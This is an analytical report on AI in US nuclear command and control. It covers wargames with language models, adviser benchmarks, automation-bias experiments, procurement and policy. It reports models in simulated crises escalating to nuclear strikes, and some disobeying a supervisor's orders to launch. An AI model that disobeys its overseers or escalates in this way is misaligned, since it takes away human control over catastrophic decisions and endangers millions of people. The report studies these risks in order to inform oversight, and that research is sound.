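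The panel agreed on keeping a human in the loop, but its members had different roles in mind for that human. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara meant the President, who would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Neuman was worried about corrupted data and wanted a person to check that the information being sent was correct. A system could meet Gebara's condition without meeting Neuman's, since a President can decide freely based on a false report.

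STRATCOM's position in 2026, under Cotton's successor, is harder to establish. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology's nuclear team went to the command's Deterrence Symposium that summer to discuss its findings on AI in NC3. This suggests continued interest but is not a statement of policy. Cotton's remarks are still the best guide, although his successor may not share his views.

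The leaders of Golden Dome, the planned US missile-defence system, have been more open. They see a key role for AI in its command and control, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. Missile defence allows equally little time for decisions, but firing an interceptor by mistake is much less dangerous than launching a nuclear missile by mistake.

### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

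Most public evidence on language models and nuclear decisions comes from experiments in which the models play governments. In an influential early experiment by Rivera and colleagues, eight copies of the same model each led a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in scenarios that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

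All five models escalated to some extent, and most did so even from the peaceful start. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues had told the models in the prompts that their actions had real consequences, and had described some of the countries as wanting to change the world order. They warn that such details probably affected the results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with similar findings in 12 newer models. Some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

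*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer and more detailed game designed at King's College London. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions.

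The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each one a number that the models could not see, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike, 850 for a nuclear threat against cities and 1,000 for all-out war. The side that chose the action with the higher number generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. The table shows how often each model reached these levels in its 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two appearances.

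| Model | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 on the scale in 95% of the games, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use. The 95% figure may somewhat overstate such use, because the scale ranks a threat against cities above an actual limited strike, so a side that only made the threat would also pass 450. Random accidents could raise any nuclear-level choice by one to three steps, and they caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

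The rules also rewarded escalation, because a side that made a concession while its rival kept pressing would lose territory. None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming". The scoring can't fully explain the models' behaviour, because GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline even though it was losing them.

GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17% of its appearances in games without a deadline and in all of its appearances in games with one, while its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne suggests that safety training gave the model a high threshold for escalation that time pressure could overcome. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne accepts that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

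Some of those scenarios strongly encouraged nuclear use. In one, the prompt told both sides that the enemy was about to strike and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, it told them that defeat meant the destruction of their government and that "all options must be considered". All three all-out wars happened in these two scenarios.

Payne's game also provides rare figures on forecasting. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. These figures overstate the models' accuracy because the lower actions are close together on the scale. A formal protest scores 3 and a border incursion scores 50, so a model that predicted a protest would be counted as correct even if the opponent made an incursion.

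Some of the worst errors came at decisive moments. One turn before a deadline, Claude had a commanding lead, took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness, and expected a demonstration explosion at most. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities, and won. A human analyst could easily make the same mistake, but it shows why a good average score gives little assurance of how a model will perform in a crisis.

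### Language models as advisers

Two experiments published in August 2026 asked models for advice instead. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models act as strategic adviser to a country in a fictional board game. The country had nuclear weapons, its opponent had none, and launching guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The prompt stated that the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent deliberately made the prompt amoral to see whether its language would change the answer.

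The language used in the runs affected whether some models launched. When its side was already certain to win without launching, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

A further test matters more to anyone planning to use such a tool, because it varied an instruction that most users would regard as a matter of formatting. Touchent kept the English prompt and added an instruction to do all the reasoning in English, and the rate at which the model recommended an unnecessary nuclear strike rose from 40% to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

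Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) set a more realistic task in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models recommended an action for a real country, such as the United States or Pakistan. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

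The models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of their answers on escalation. The share recommending either nuclear use or nuclear threats ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. This share rose significantly for three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points, when the prompt included sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike.

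The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that the next answer might be different. The researchers used a setting that lets answers vary. A stricter setting would probably make the answers more repeatable, but it would not make them more correct. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use the most often.

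GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, with very different results:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader of a nuclear power competing for territory | Reached 450 or higher in 64% of appearances |
| Touchent | Adviser whose leaders expected to win, with no risk of retaliation | Launched in every English run |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real country, choosing from five actions | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

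The percentages measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. But across the tests, the same model ranged from almost never recommending a nuclear strike to always recommending one, probably because the tests were designed differently. None of these figures can be treated as a general rate at which language models recommend nuclear war. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may behave differently.

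### Why playing a leader is a different test

A model playing a leader chooses an action and the game carries it out, but a person who receives a model's advice can reject it, ask what it is based on or telephone someone else. The two roles also call for different skills. Payne's models were trying to win, so bluffing and taking risks made sense, whereas a good adviser gets the facts right, includes the sensible options and makes clear what nobody knows. A model that plays recklessly could therefore still be a useful adviser, and one that plays cautiously could still put invented missile counts in its summaries.

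Jensen and colleagues come closer to testing advice, but they say that a single multiple-choice question does not resemble real use. The models could not ask for more information or suggest consulting an ally. The study also had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether 8% or 23% is higher than the rate among experts. A better test would put experienced staff through the same simulated crisis with and without the tool, and include some false reports. Researchers could then compare the briefings, options and final decisions, including how often people accepted the software's mistakes.

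The experiments in which models play leaders are more relevant to forecasting. If planners have a language model play Russia in a thousand wargames, their forecast of Russia's behaviour will be based on how the model tends to play. If the model never makes concessions, the forecast would be that Russia won't either, which might persuade planners that only a harsher response could work.

In the benchmark, the models' advice also varied by country. They recommended nuclear threats or use 31% of the time for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies, and some answers cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But a planner would need to know whether a forecast reflected North Korea's actual policy or just its reputation in the training data.

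### What the tools could add

The best argument for these tools is that people in a crisis tend to fix on one explanation and a few familiar responses. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argues that AI could help people understand how a conflict might escalate, while humans keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Payne's transcripts offer some support. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a coming first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it described the same kind of danger but escalated. Escalating was a serious failure for a player, but an adviser's job is to point out the danger, which Claude did in both games.

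Models can also suggest options they were not given. Jensen and colleagues reran some of the escalation questions with "none of the above" as a choice, and the models picked it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the topics, their alternatives often combined listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. This would be useful to staff preparing for a crisis, but less so to a President with seven minutes to decide, who could spend only 42 seconds on each of ten options.

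*Managing Escalation* notes that models can generate ideas without human emotion. Emotion can distort judgement, but it also helps leaders imagine the consequences of a war. The paper also says that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to see the situation as the opponent does, or to slow events down so that tempers can cool. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which heavily computerised wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use, possibly because the computer models left out the moral and human consequences.

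The time saved would be most useful in a slow crisis, for example if a President asked during a conventional war for an option that nobody had prepared. Cotton's couple of minutes would then replace a couple of hours. But staff use those hours for checking as well as drafting, and may notice that a target is next to a hospital, that a report is out of date or that the President's question was ambiguous. Software can make the drafting much faster, but commanders would have to protect the time for checking, because a President who knows that new options take two minutes may not want to wait longer.

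## Whether people can still judge the machine's advice

All the software described so far would pass its output to a person, whom officials treat as the main safeguard. This safeguard works only if the person can tell when the output is wrong. People may accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias) or reject output that is correct (algorithm aversion). *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that AI changes a person's work more than it replaces the person, because it moves "elements of judgment deeper into the system". A President could therefore have very little left to judge even while keeping full authority over a launch.

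### How advice can settle a decision

Omissions are as hard to notice in a list of options as in a summary. Suppose a briefing offers the President a large strike, a limited strike and a strike on command posts, but leaves out waiting five minutes for radar data. The President may think hard and choose the limited strike, but the most important question, whether to wait, was settled when the list was drawn up. A launch that the warning system misses is the extreme case, because the watch team has no output to doubt.

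The order of the options matters too, because people tend to favour whatever comes first. Some election authorities rotate the names on ballots for this reason. In a one-minute briefing, the commander might describe the first option in detail and the third in a sentence, and a President who preferred the third would have little time to argue for it.

People can accept or reject a single confidence score but can't check it, and they may count the same evidence twice. In the earlier illustrative example, one sensor alarm meant about a 1% chance of attack, and two independent alarms meant 91%. An officer might notice a bright spot on the infrared display, then read a high score that the software calculated from the same pictures. If the officer treats the score as a second independent alarm, their estimate rises from about 1% to 91% with no new evidence.

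Checking also takes time. An officer who needs 30 seconds to read an original report can read six in the three minutes that Blair's timeline gives the warning teams. If a summary draws on 40 reports and one of them is badly wrong, six chosen at random would include it only 15% of the time.

Software may also leave fewer people to notice a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an estimate that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, needed only 20 people to match the work of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Adding people helps only if they have different information. If three people each catch 80% of errors independently, fewer than 1% of errors get past all three. If all three read the same summary and the error is an omission from it, the others will probably miss what the first person misses, and nearly 20%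 of such errors could get through.

### Experiments on people who receive AI advice

In the largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds in which they saw a picture of an aircraft with some of its features hidden. They had seven or ten seconds to say whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In some rounds they got no advice. In the others, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

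Participants who received advice changed their answer in 23% of rounds. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right about half the time, so it must have contradicted the first answer in about half the rounds. If people rarely dropped an answer that the advice supported, they switched to the advised answer in nearly half of the disagreements. This was understandable, because they had averaged only 53% during practice, barely better than guessing, and did not know that the advice was no better.

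Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, and their results fit. The estimated rate of switching answers after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those in the middle and 16% among those with the most, although few participants were near the top of the scale. These rates include switches to the right answer as well as to the wrong one, so they are not error rates.

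Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Those percentages appear to count rounds with correct advice in the total. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

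Even the higher figures understate the problem, because only people who start with the right answer can be misled into abandoning it. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, wrong AI advice led roughly 10% of the cadets and 35% of the public to abandon a correct answer.

Military training may explain the gap, but the comparison cannot establish this. The cadets were better at the task from the start, 72% were men, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. Training is still a reasonable guess, because the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and knowledge of AI.

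Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust far more common than over-trust. This figure is probably much too high. Its denominator matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the rejections amount to about 90% of the rounds in which it was right. Since the cadets were usually right without help, most of these "rejections" were probably rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and kept that answer when the advice agreed.

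In both experiments, participants studied the aircraft and committed to an answer before they received any advice. An officer on a warning team may see the software's conclusion first and the underlying data later or never, so reliance in a real command centre could be higher. It could also be lower, since a wrong answer in a survey has no consequences and Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. Neither experiment tested how people react when software misses something.

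The cadets had military training, as warning officers do, but they were students of about 22 taking a 12-minute survey for bonus marks. A warning officer works in a team, knows the displays well and can telephone other command posts. The public sample resembles warning officers even less, because its members had neither training nor colleagues.

A President differs from both groups. Horowitz and Kahn say that identifying aircraft is work for fairly junior personnel, "rather than elites working in the White House". A President may be closer to the public than to the cadets in having rarely practised the task. But a President would also have advisers on the line and responsibility for millions of lives, and it's hard to say whether that would increase or reduce reliance on a machine.

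### Cases from combat

The crews of Patriot air-defence batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq resembled warning officers much more closely. They were trained soldiers who had to act on a computer's classification of a radar track, with little time and lives at stake. On 22 March a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later a battery locked on to an American F-16 but did not fire. About a week after that, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*.

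The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. The radio system for identifying friendly aircraft had also performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, the command found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures.

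Those procedures were part of the problem. The Board called them "largely automatic" and said operators "were trained to trust the system's software". That suited the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, and it worked against missiles in Iraq, where crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. Two shootdowns in that many sorties is a very low error rate, yet two of the eleven targets in these engagements were friendly aircraft. The imbalance is even greater in nuclear warning, because satellites constantly detect launches and none so far has been a nuclear attack on the United States.

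Patriot crews also had little outside help. The Board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone", in some cases with a weak connection even to its own battalion headquarters. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the Patriot shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures, so they don't isolate the effect of automation bias. They are still strong evidence that the power to hold fire may be of little use when training and procedures are based on the assumption that the software is right.

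In a more recent case, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including about 120 children. The cause is still disputed. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) writes that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting had contributed, along with outdated intelligence and old satellite images. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites sources who blamed analysts for working from old information, and argues that AI would probably have noticed the changes to the site.

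### Rejecting a machine that is right

Human intervention doesn't always make an outcome more peaceful. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In nuclear warning, the same kind of distrust could lead officers to dismiss a real attack. They have good reason to be sceptical after so many false alarms. Petrov's belief that nobody would start a war with five missiles helped him recognise a false alarm in 1983, but he would have found it just as convincing if the missiles had been real. The harm from such a mistake depends on launch policy. Five minutes of doubt could prevent a President from launching the silo missiles before they were hit, though submarines could still retaliate.

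Overruling the machine can also increase the total number of errors. Suppose software assesses 1,000 events and gets ten wrong. An officer catches eight of the ten but also wrongly overrules 2% of the 990 correct assessments, or about 20. The total rises from 10 errors to 22. The officer reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × d

where e is the software's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the officer catches, and d is the share of correct outputs that the officer wrongly rejects. With e at 1% and c at 80%, d has to stay below about 0.8%. The more accurate the software, the harder it is for a person to improve on it.

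This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they aren't. If the eight errors the officer caught were false reports of an attack, and the 20 new ones only prompted a second look at a real missile test, the officer would still do more good than harm. Commanders need to decide in advance which errors they most want people to catch, because training an officer to doubt alarms will also make the officer slower to accept a real one.

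### Remedies and the evidence for them

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and processes. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the machine's answer afterwards matters most. Checking after a nuclear launch would be too late, so it has to happen in exercises. The experiments directly tested only one of the five measures below, stated uncertainty, and only in a limited form.

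**Training with deliberate errors.** Instructors can feed trainees wrong outputs to teach them to recognise errors. The evidence is indirect. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Crews whose software is rarely wrong may therefore need this training most. But if instructors make one output in ten wrong when the true error rate is one in ten thousand, trainees may learn to reject accurate warnings.

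Officers may judge a machine's advice better if they can also see the raw data. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched to AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they could see less of the aircraft. That suggests people rely less on advice they can check, but the harder rounds also came last, so the cause isn't certain. The alarm of November 1979 is better evidence, because officers with separate sensor displays saw within a minute that something was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs prompt users to verify an output independently, while simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. A display that made officers record their own reading before revealing the software's score would probably help more than one that explained the score. Infrared images would be of little use to a President,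 who has to rely on officers to check them.

Neither experiment tested teams, so the support for using an independent second team comes from past alarms, such as June 1980, when Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD and learned that it had no sign of a launch. A second team needs its own data, or it will repeat the first team's mistakes. Commanders also need a rule for when the teams disagree. If each team independently dismisses 5% of real attacks, requiring both to confirm an attack would mean missing nearly 10% of them. Requiring only one to confirm would reduce that to 0.25% but let through more false alarms.

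**Stated uncertainty.** When Horowitz and Kahn described an AI algorithm as extensively tested instead of still in testing, people switched to its advice only about 1.7 percentage points more often. In the West Point comparison, the description made almost no difference to the public, but cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the source was well tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues read this as well-calibrated trust. But the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so cadets gained nothing by trusting the "extensively tested" source more. Officers who pay attention to test results are also easier to mislead with unreliable ones. Neither study tested a separate probability for each recommendation, which a warning display would be more likely to show.

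**Procedures that add time.** Neither study measured the effect of extra time on its own. If Albergotti's account of Minab is right, time may not be enough, because reviewers normally look over such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Extra time helps most when new evidence arrives during it. For nuclear warning, commanders could adopt a rule that nobody asks the President for a decision until the radar reports are in. In Blair's timeline, those reports could arrive as late as minute fifteen, leaving about two minutes to decide instead of seven, unless the President was willing to risk losing the silo missiles.

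## How the software is bought, tested and approved

Training and procedures can guard against faulty software only where commanders know they are relying on software. Some machine learning will arrive through large, visible purchases, such as a new family of warning satellites, and some through routine updates to systems already in service. It can also reach nuclear commanders when a conventional system such as Maven produces information they use. The Pentagon has procedures for approving new and updated nuclear systems, but nuclear reviewers may never examine conventional software.

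### Three routes into NC3

Replacement programmes are the easiest route to trace because Congress funds many of them by name. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for a new airborne command post, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO puts the cost of a network of missile-tracking satellites in low orbit at nearly $35 billion through fiscal 2029. The network is already late and over its initial cost estimates, according to GAO's *Can DOD's Ambitious New Missile-Threat Tracking System Deliver?* (2026). Each satellite lasts about five years, and if its replacement has a different camera, engineers will have to collect new training data or show that the old data still fit.

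GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. A model chosen at the start would be badly out of date by then, so engineers will want to replace it in an update. An update could also replace a hand-written glare filter with a trained one in a system that has been running for years. Outsiders would probably not notice, because the satellite, the screens and the system's name would stay the same.

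Old equipment limits what updates can do. Participants in the 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop thought much of NC3 was too outdated to run AI. But when a replacement fails, updating the old system may be the only option. Chomsky reports in *U.S. Space Force cancels $6.27 billion GPS ground system program after delays* that the Pentagon cancelled the new ground system for GPS satellites in April 2026 and turned to upgrading the existing one.

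Conventional systems can influence a nuclear decision without any change to NC3. Suppose an image model in Maven miscounts the missile trucks at a Russian garrison, so that most appear to have left. An analyst puts the count in an intelligence summary, and officers who read it become too willing to believe a false alarm from a satellite.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran Project Maven, thinks leaders pay too little attention to this route. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, but that its spread into neighbouring systems is "all but certain". The claim about intentions is hard to reconcile with what General Cotton told the Senate six months earlier. The prediction about neighbouring systems is much more likely to be right,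 given how many people already use Maven.

### Entanglement

Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, networks or command posts between conventional and nuclear missions. Writers on nuclear strategy usually worry about attacks on these shared systems. For example, an enemy that blinds a satellite to protect its own short-range missiles also blinds part of the US nuclear warning system, and Washington might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack.

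Shared software can cause problems even without an attack. Regional commanders share the infrared satellites with NORAD but accept more false reports in exchange for speed. If engineers retrained a shared detector to pick up fainter short-range launches, the change would please regional users but could send more false reports to NORAD. A test that covered only the regional mission would not reveal the problem.

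Hays writes that NC3 modernisation has to fit with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors and commanders of all the armed services. The increased sharing should give nuclear commanders more information and more ways to communicate, but it will also let errors in conventional software spread further.

Information from conventional systems can go unexamined in a nuclear review because reviewers work from a list of nuclear systems. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and even the fullest official descriptions leave out a "staggering number" of other networks that feed into them or could do so. A team reviewing a listed system would examine its code, connections and operators, but would have little reason to ask how an analyst in another agency had arrived at information such as a count of trucks.

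Nuclear commanders may not know that software contributed to a briefing. Suppose a report passes through four offices, and each has a 90% chance of keeping the note that a model produced a count in it. The note would reach the final briefing about 66% of the time. Shanahan wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI, such as a language model, contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. This would be easy and sensible, but the rule should also cover image classifiers, because a classifier's miscount can do as much harm as a sentence invented by a language model.

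Nuclear reviewers could not realistically inspect every conventional system, and trying to would delay tools that troops need. It would be more practical to require staff who add information to a nuclear briefing to state which facts came from software, how often that software is wrong and whether a person had checked the original evidence. Shanahan also recommends studying how AI in conventional systems might affect nuclear decisions, although he accepts that no current simulation can capture all of NC3 in a real crisis.

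### Who sets requirements, pays and approves

STRATCOM's commander sets the operational requirements for NC3, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Admiral Richard Correll has held the post since December 2025. The command's NC3 Enterprise Center coordinates work across the separate systems. To find new suppliers, it has invited businesses and universities with promising technology to join an "NC3 Innovation Alliance", according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*.

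Correll has said less in public about AI than Cotton did. At STRATCOM's annual Deterrence Symposium, he listed modernising NC3 and integrating AI among the Pentagon's current tasks, according to Salem's article *STRATCOM*. He named them separately, so the remark shows that AI is a priority but does not confirm a plan to use it in NC3.

STRATCOM can ask for a capability, but the armed services hold most of the money, so a service can delay the capability if another programme needs the funds more.

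Several other offices have a say. The Pentagon's chief information officer sets the rules for securing its networks. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is responsible for testing and assurance of AI. The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy departments that includes STRATCOM's commander, endorses military requirements for nuclear weapons. Congress decides how much to spend and can attach conditions to the money. If the Space Force wanted to add a machine-learning model to detect launches, most of these offices could be involved, but it isn't clear which would make the final decision on whether the model was accurate enough.

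### FORGE, the ground system for new warning satellites

These routes can overlap, as they do in the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), the ground system for the Next-Gen OPIR warning satellites. One part of FORGE controls the satellites, and another processes their infrared data to produce missile reports. A learned launch detector would fit naturally in the data-processing part.

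The Space Force split the troubled programme into smaller pieces in 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025). Officials expected the control part to be fully working in 2028, and BAE Systems has a $151 million contract for its next phase. The data-processing part, which SciTec builds, is further ahead. The Space Force accepted a second delivery on 23 September 2025 for use by the warning squadron at Buckley, according to Oxford's *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (2025).

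Edwards (2025), in *SciTec's FORGE Missile Warning System Achieves Space Force Operational Acceptance*, also describes this as an operational delivery, so at least some of FORGE is no longer just a prototype. We can still only infer that FORGE uses machine learning. Oxford writes that the new version would "sharpen accuracy", which could describe a trained classifier or a better hand-written filter.

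FORGE's modular design would make a learned detector easy to add later. A Space Force officer told Breaking Defense that this structure "allows us to constantly improve and adapt". This is good engineering, because operators shouldn't have to wait ten years for a repair. But a learned detector could also be added as a single new module long after the tests the Space Force relied on when it accepted the system.

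The total cost of FORGE is hard to separate from that of the satellites. Pentagon budget text reproduced by HigherGov, a contracting-data service, describes FORGE as one segment of Next-Gen OPIR. GAO's 2026 assessment has entries for the two groups of satellites but none for FORGE. An earlier GAO review, covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine, found planned spending of $24.77 billion over five years on five missile-warning and tracking programmes, one of which includes FORGE.

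GAO reports that the Space Force finished the first satellite in January 2026, four months late, and expected to launch it no earlier than October. The subcontractor for the main instrument reported a cost overrun of about $340 million, which it blamed on complex software and engineering problems. Tests of the flight software had found so many anomalies that the company hired more testers and ran tests around the clock. Software makes up about 5% of the programme's cost, and GAO does not say that any of it uses machine learning.

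The programme also has no spare time before either satellite launches. Its managers therefore have good reason to leave a machine-learning component for a later update and, if they include it now, some reason to shorten its tests. GAO criticised another missile-warning programme for starting on its next group of satellites two years before the planned launch of the first, which leaves little chance to learn from experience in orbit.

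### The June 2026 push for speed

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing rules so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. It also gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a policy on AI in national security systems, update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and issue a classified annex.

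The memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but the new policy should apply to NC3 because the legal category of national security systems includes systems for commanding military forces. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious stance. Small Wars Journal compares the memorandum with President Biden's policy, while Klare compares it with the relatively free hand that Trump first gave AI companies.

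The memorandum offers some support for both readings. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule on changes would help testers, because a supplier's unannounced update could make earlier test results worthless. But officials had the same 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review as they had to speed up purchasing, and the memorandum does not require the faster purchases to wait for those methods.

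Trump also rescinded Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. That guidance included a 2024 framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a President's decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" covers warning and advice. Congress separately declared, in the defence act for fiscal 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out such a decision. The passage Hays quotes from that act doesn't clearly protect the human role in warning, though the classified annex may.

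### Congress in 2026 and 2027

Congress put several checks on military AI into the defence act for fiscal 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the Pentagon must write a security policy for all its AI and machine-learning systems that covers threats such as poisoned data. A new team must write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures. The act also limits funds for the project to connect the services' sensors and commanders. That limit applies until the Pentagon produces a way to guide the investment and measure progress.

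The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes early proposals from its strategic forces subcommittee, dated May 2026. The subcommittee asked for a briefing on satellite terminals that use AI to combine sensor data for missile defence, but proposed nothing on AI in NC3.

It also proposed that the Pentagon report on its plans for nuclear forces and their command system every four years instead of every two. The cost estimates in those reports would cover five years, the span of the Pentagon's usual budget plan, instead of ten. Fewer reports would save work, but software can change many times in four years, and Congress would have fewer regular occasions to ask about it.

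Money does not appear to be the main constraint. The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended about $92 billion more than the President's discretionary request in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, for priorities that include modernising strategic forces and missile defence. Proposals in the defence bills to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons would not determine which software may be used to inform the President.

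### What the existing checks cover

The United States already has several checks for different faults in nuclear systems, but none focuses on whether a learned model gives the right answer.

| Check | Who carries it out | What it examines | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear surety | The Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration | Accidents, theft, and arming or launching a weapon without authority | A false warning that leads to a valid order |
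| Yearly cyber assessment | STRATCOM and US Cyber Command | Whether nuclear command and control could keep working through a cyberattack | Mistakes that involve no attacker |
| Failsafe Review | Independent reviewers, at the request of Congress | The safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and ITW/AA | Software added after the review |
| Authority to operate | An official who accepts a system's security risks | Protection against intruders | Whether the system's answers are right |
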